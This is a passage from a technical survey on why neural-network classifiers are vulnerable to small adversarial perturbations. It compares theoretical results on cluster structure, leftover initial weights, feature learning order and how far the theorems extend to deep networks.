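Min and Vidal compare two classifiers. One uses ordinary ReLUs and has units pointing only in the average direction of each class. The other uses p of at least 2 and has units pointing at the individual clusters. Both are accurate on clean inputs if the clusters are tight enough, but their robustness differs. The table gives the approximate length of the smallest perturbation that defeats each classifier, where the cluster centres are 1.41 apart.

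| Number of clusters | Units for class averages, p = 1 | Units for individual clusters, p ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The second classifier withstands changes up to about half the distance between clusters, the most any accurate classifier could guarantee for every cluster. The power p explains much of this. Suppose an attacker spreads a perturbation of length b equally over m clusters of the wrong class. With ordinary ReLUs (p = 1) pointing at individual clusters and no biases, the combined response is b√m, so spreading helps the attacker. With p = 2 it is b² for any m, and with larger p it falls as m grows. Learning the individual clusters is therefore not enough for robustness, as the fragile network in Vardi and colleagues' example also shows.

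These robustness theorems concern classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed by hand, not trained ones. They conjecture that gradient flow from very small random weights leads to the first classifier when p = 1, and to the second when p is at least 3 but not too large. With a very large p, almost every unit's output is close to zero and training stalls. A preliminary analysis and experiments support the conjecture. Min and Vidal also report that two-layer networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets.

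By contrast, Frei and colleagues prove their fragility result for trained networks, provided that gradient flow reaches a low enough loss. Together, the two papers suggest that robustness depends on how well the architecture matches the structure of the data, and that gradient training does not inherently make networks fragile.

### Directions that the data do not use

Training can also leave a network fragile in directions about which the data provide no information. The gradient of the loss on one example with respect to a first-layer hidden unit's weights is a multiple of that example's input, so every update to those weights is a combination of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a linear subspace, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to that subspace keeps its initial value unless training also penalises large weights.

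An attacker can use the leftover initial weights, which have no effect on natural inputs. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs of typical size 1, and suppose the data occupy only 20 dimensions. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, the part perpendicular to the data has a length of almost exactly 1. For an input with a score of 1, a change of length 1 in that direction, less than 2% of the input's length, is enough to reach the boundary. If the initial weights were ten times smaller, this distance would be 10.

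Melamed and colleagues proved in 2023 that two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in a linear subspace are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations perpendicular to that subspace, and that smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights can reduce this vulnerability. Haldar and colleagues found in 2024 that a larger difference between the dimension of the data and that of the input space makes two-layer networks more vulnerable without affecting generalisation. This is one possible reason why adversarial examples in experiments tend to leave the data manifold.

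The mechanism differs from the one that Frei and colleagues describe, in which the perturbation is a combination of cluster centres and so lies in the space that the data span. If training continued forever, the unused initial weights would become negligible, because they would keep their size while the learned weights grew. Real training stops long before that, so both mechanisms could operate in the same network. Photographs also vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so training does change the weights in those directions, but slowly where the variation is small.

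### Which features training learns first

In 2024, Li and Li studied how a two-layer convolutional network learns from constructed data with sparse robust features and dense non-robust ones. They proved that the network learns mainly the non-robust features under standard training, and that adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, is a simple example. If a linear classifier starts with all weights at zero, the first gradient step sets each weight in proportion to the feature's average agreement with the label, which is 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. The strong feature then contributes 0.9² = 0.81 to the average score and the weak ones contribute 10,000 × 0.03² = 9, so more than 90% of the score comes from the weak, fragile features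 after a single step.

In adversarial training, unlike standard training, the attack turns the weak features' average agreement negative (−0.03), so the next update lowers their weights. The strong feature still has an agreement of 0.84.

### From two layers to deep networks

The margin theorem covers deep homogeneous networks, but the proofs that its stationary points are fragile cover only two-layer networks. Many modern networks are not homogeneous, for example because they have skip connections, although Kunin and colleagues have extended the theorem to a broader family of networks.

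The assumptions about data are also restrictive. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, with exactly perpendicular centres and σ = 1/√d, the condition of Frei and colleagues allows at most nine clusters. At σ = 1, data of that dimension cannot meet the condition at all. The condition also implies that a linear classifier can separate the two classes almost perfectly, which is far from possible for photographs in different classes. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds with many more clusters, even when no linear classifier can separate the data.

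The limit of endless training is also far from ordinary practice. To approach it, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰ and had to keep raising the learning rate. The theorems do not establish how fragile a network is when training stops at an ordinary loss.

Some of their predictions nevertheless match experiments on deep networks. Wide networks remain fragile after standard training, a single perturbation can fool a network on many images, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks. These observations support the analyses only weakly, because non-robust features and random initial weights could also explain some of them. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but hardly any other, so a perturbation shared by all trained networks cannot account for every failure.

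A more specific test would use the dependence on the number of clusters, k. An experimenter could group more and more kinds of object into two classes, keep the distances between the kinds similar, and check whether the smallest successful perturbation shrinks roughly like 1/√k while clean accuracy stays high.
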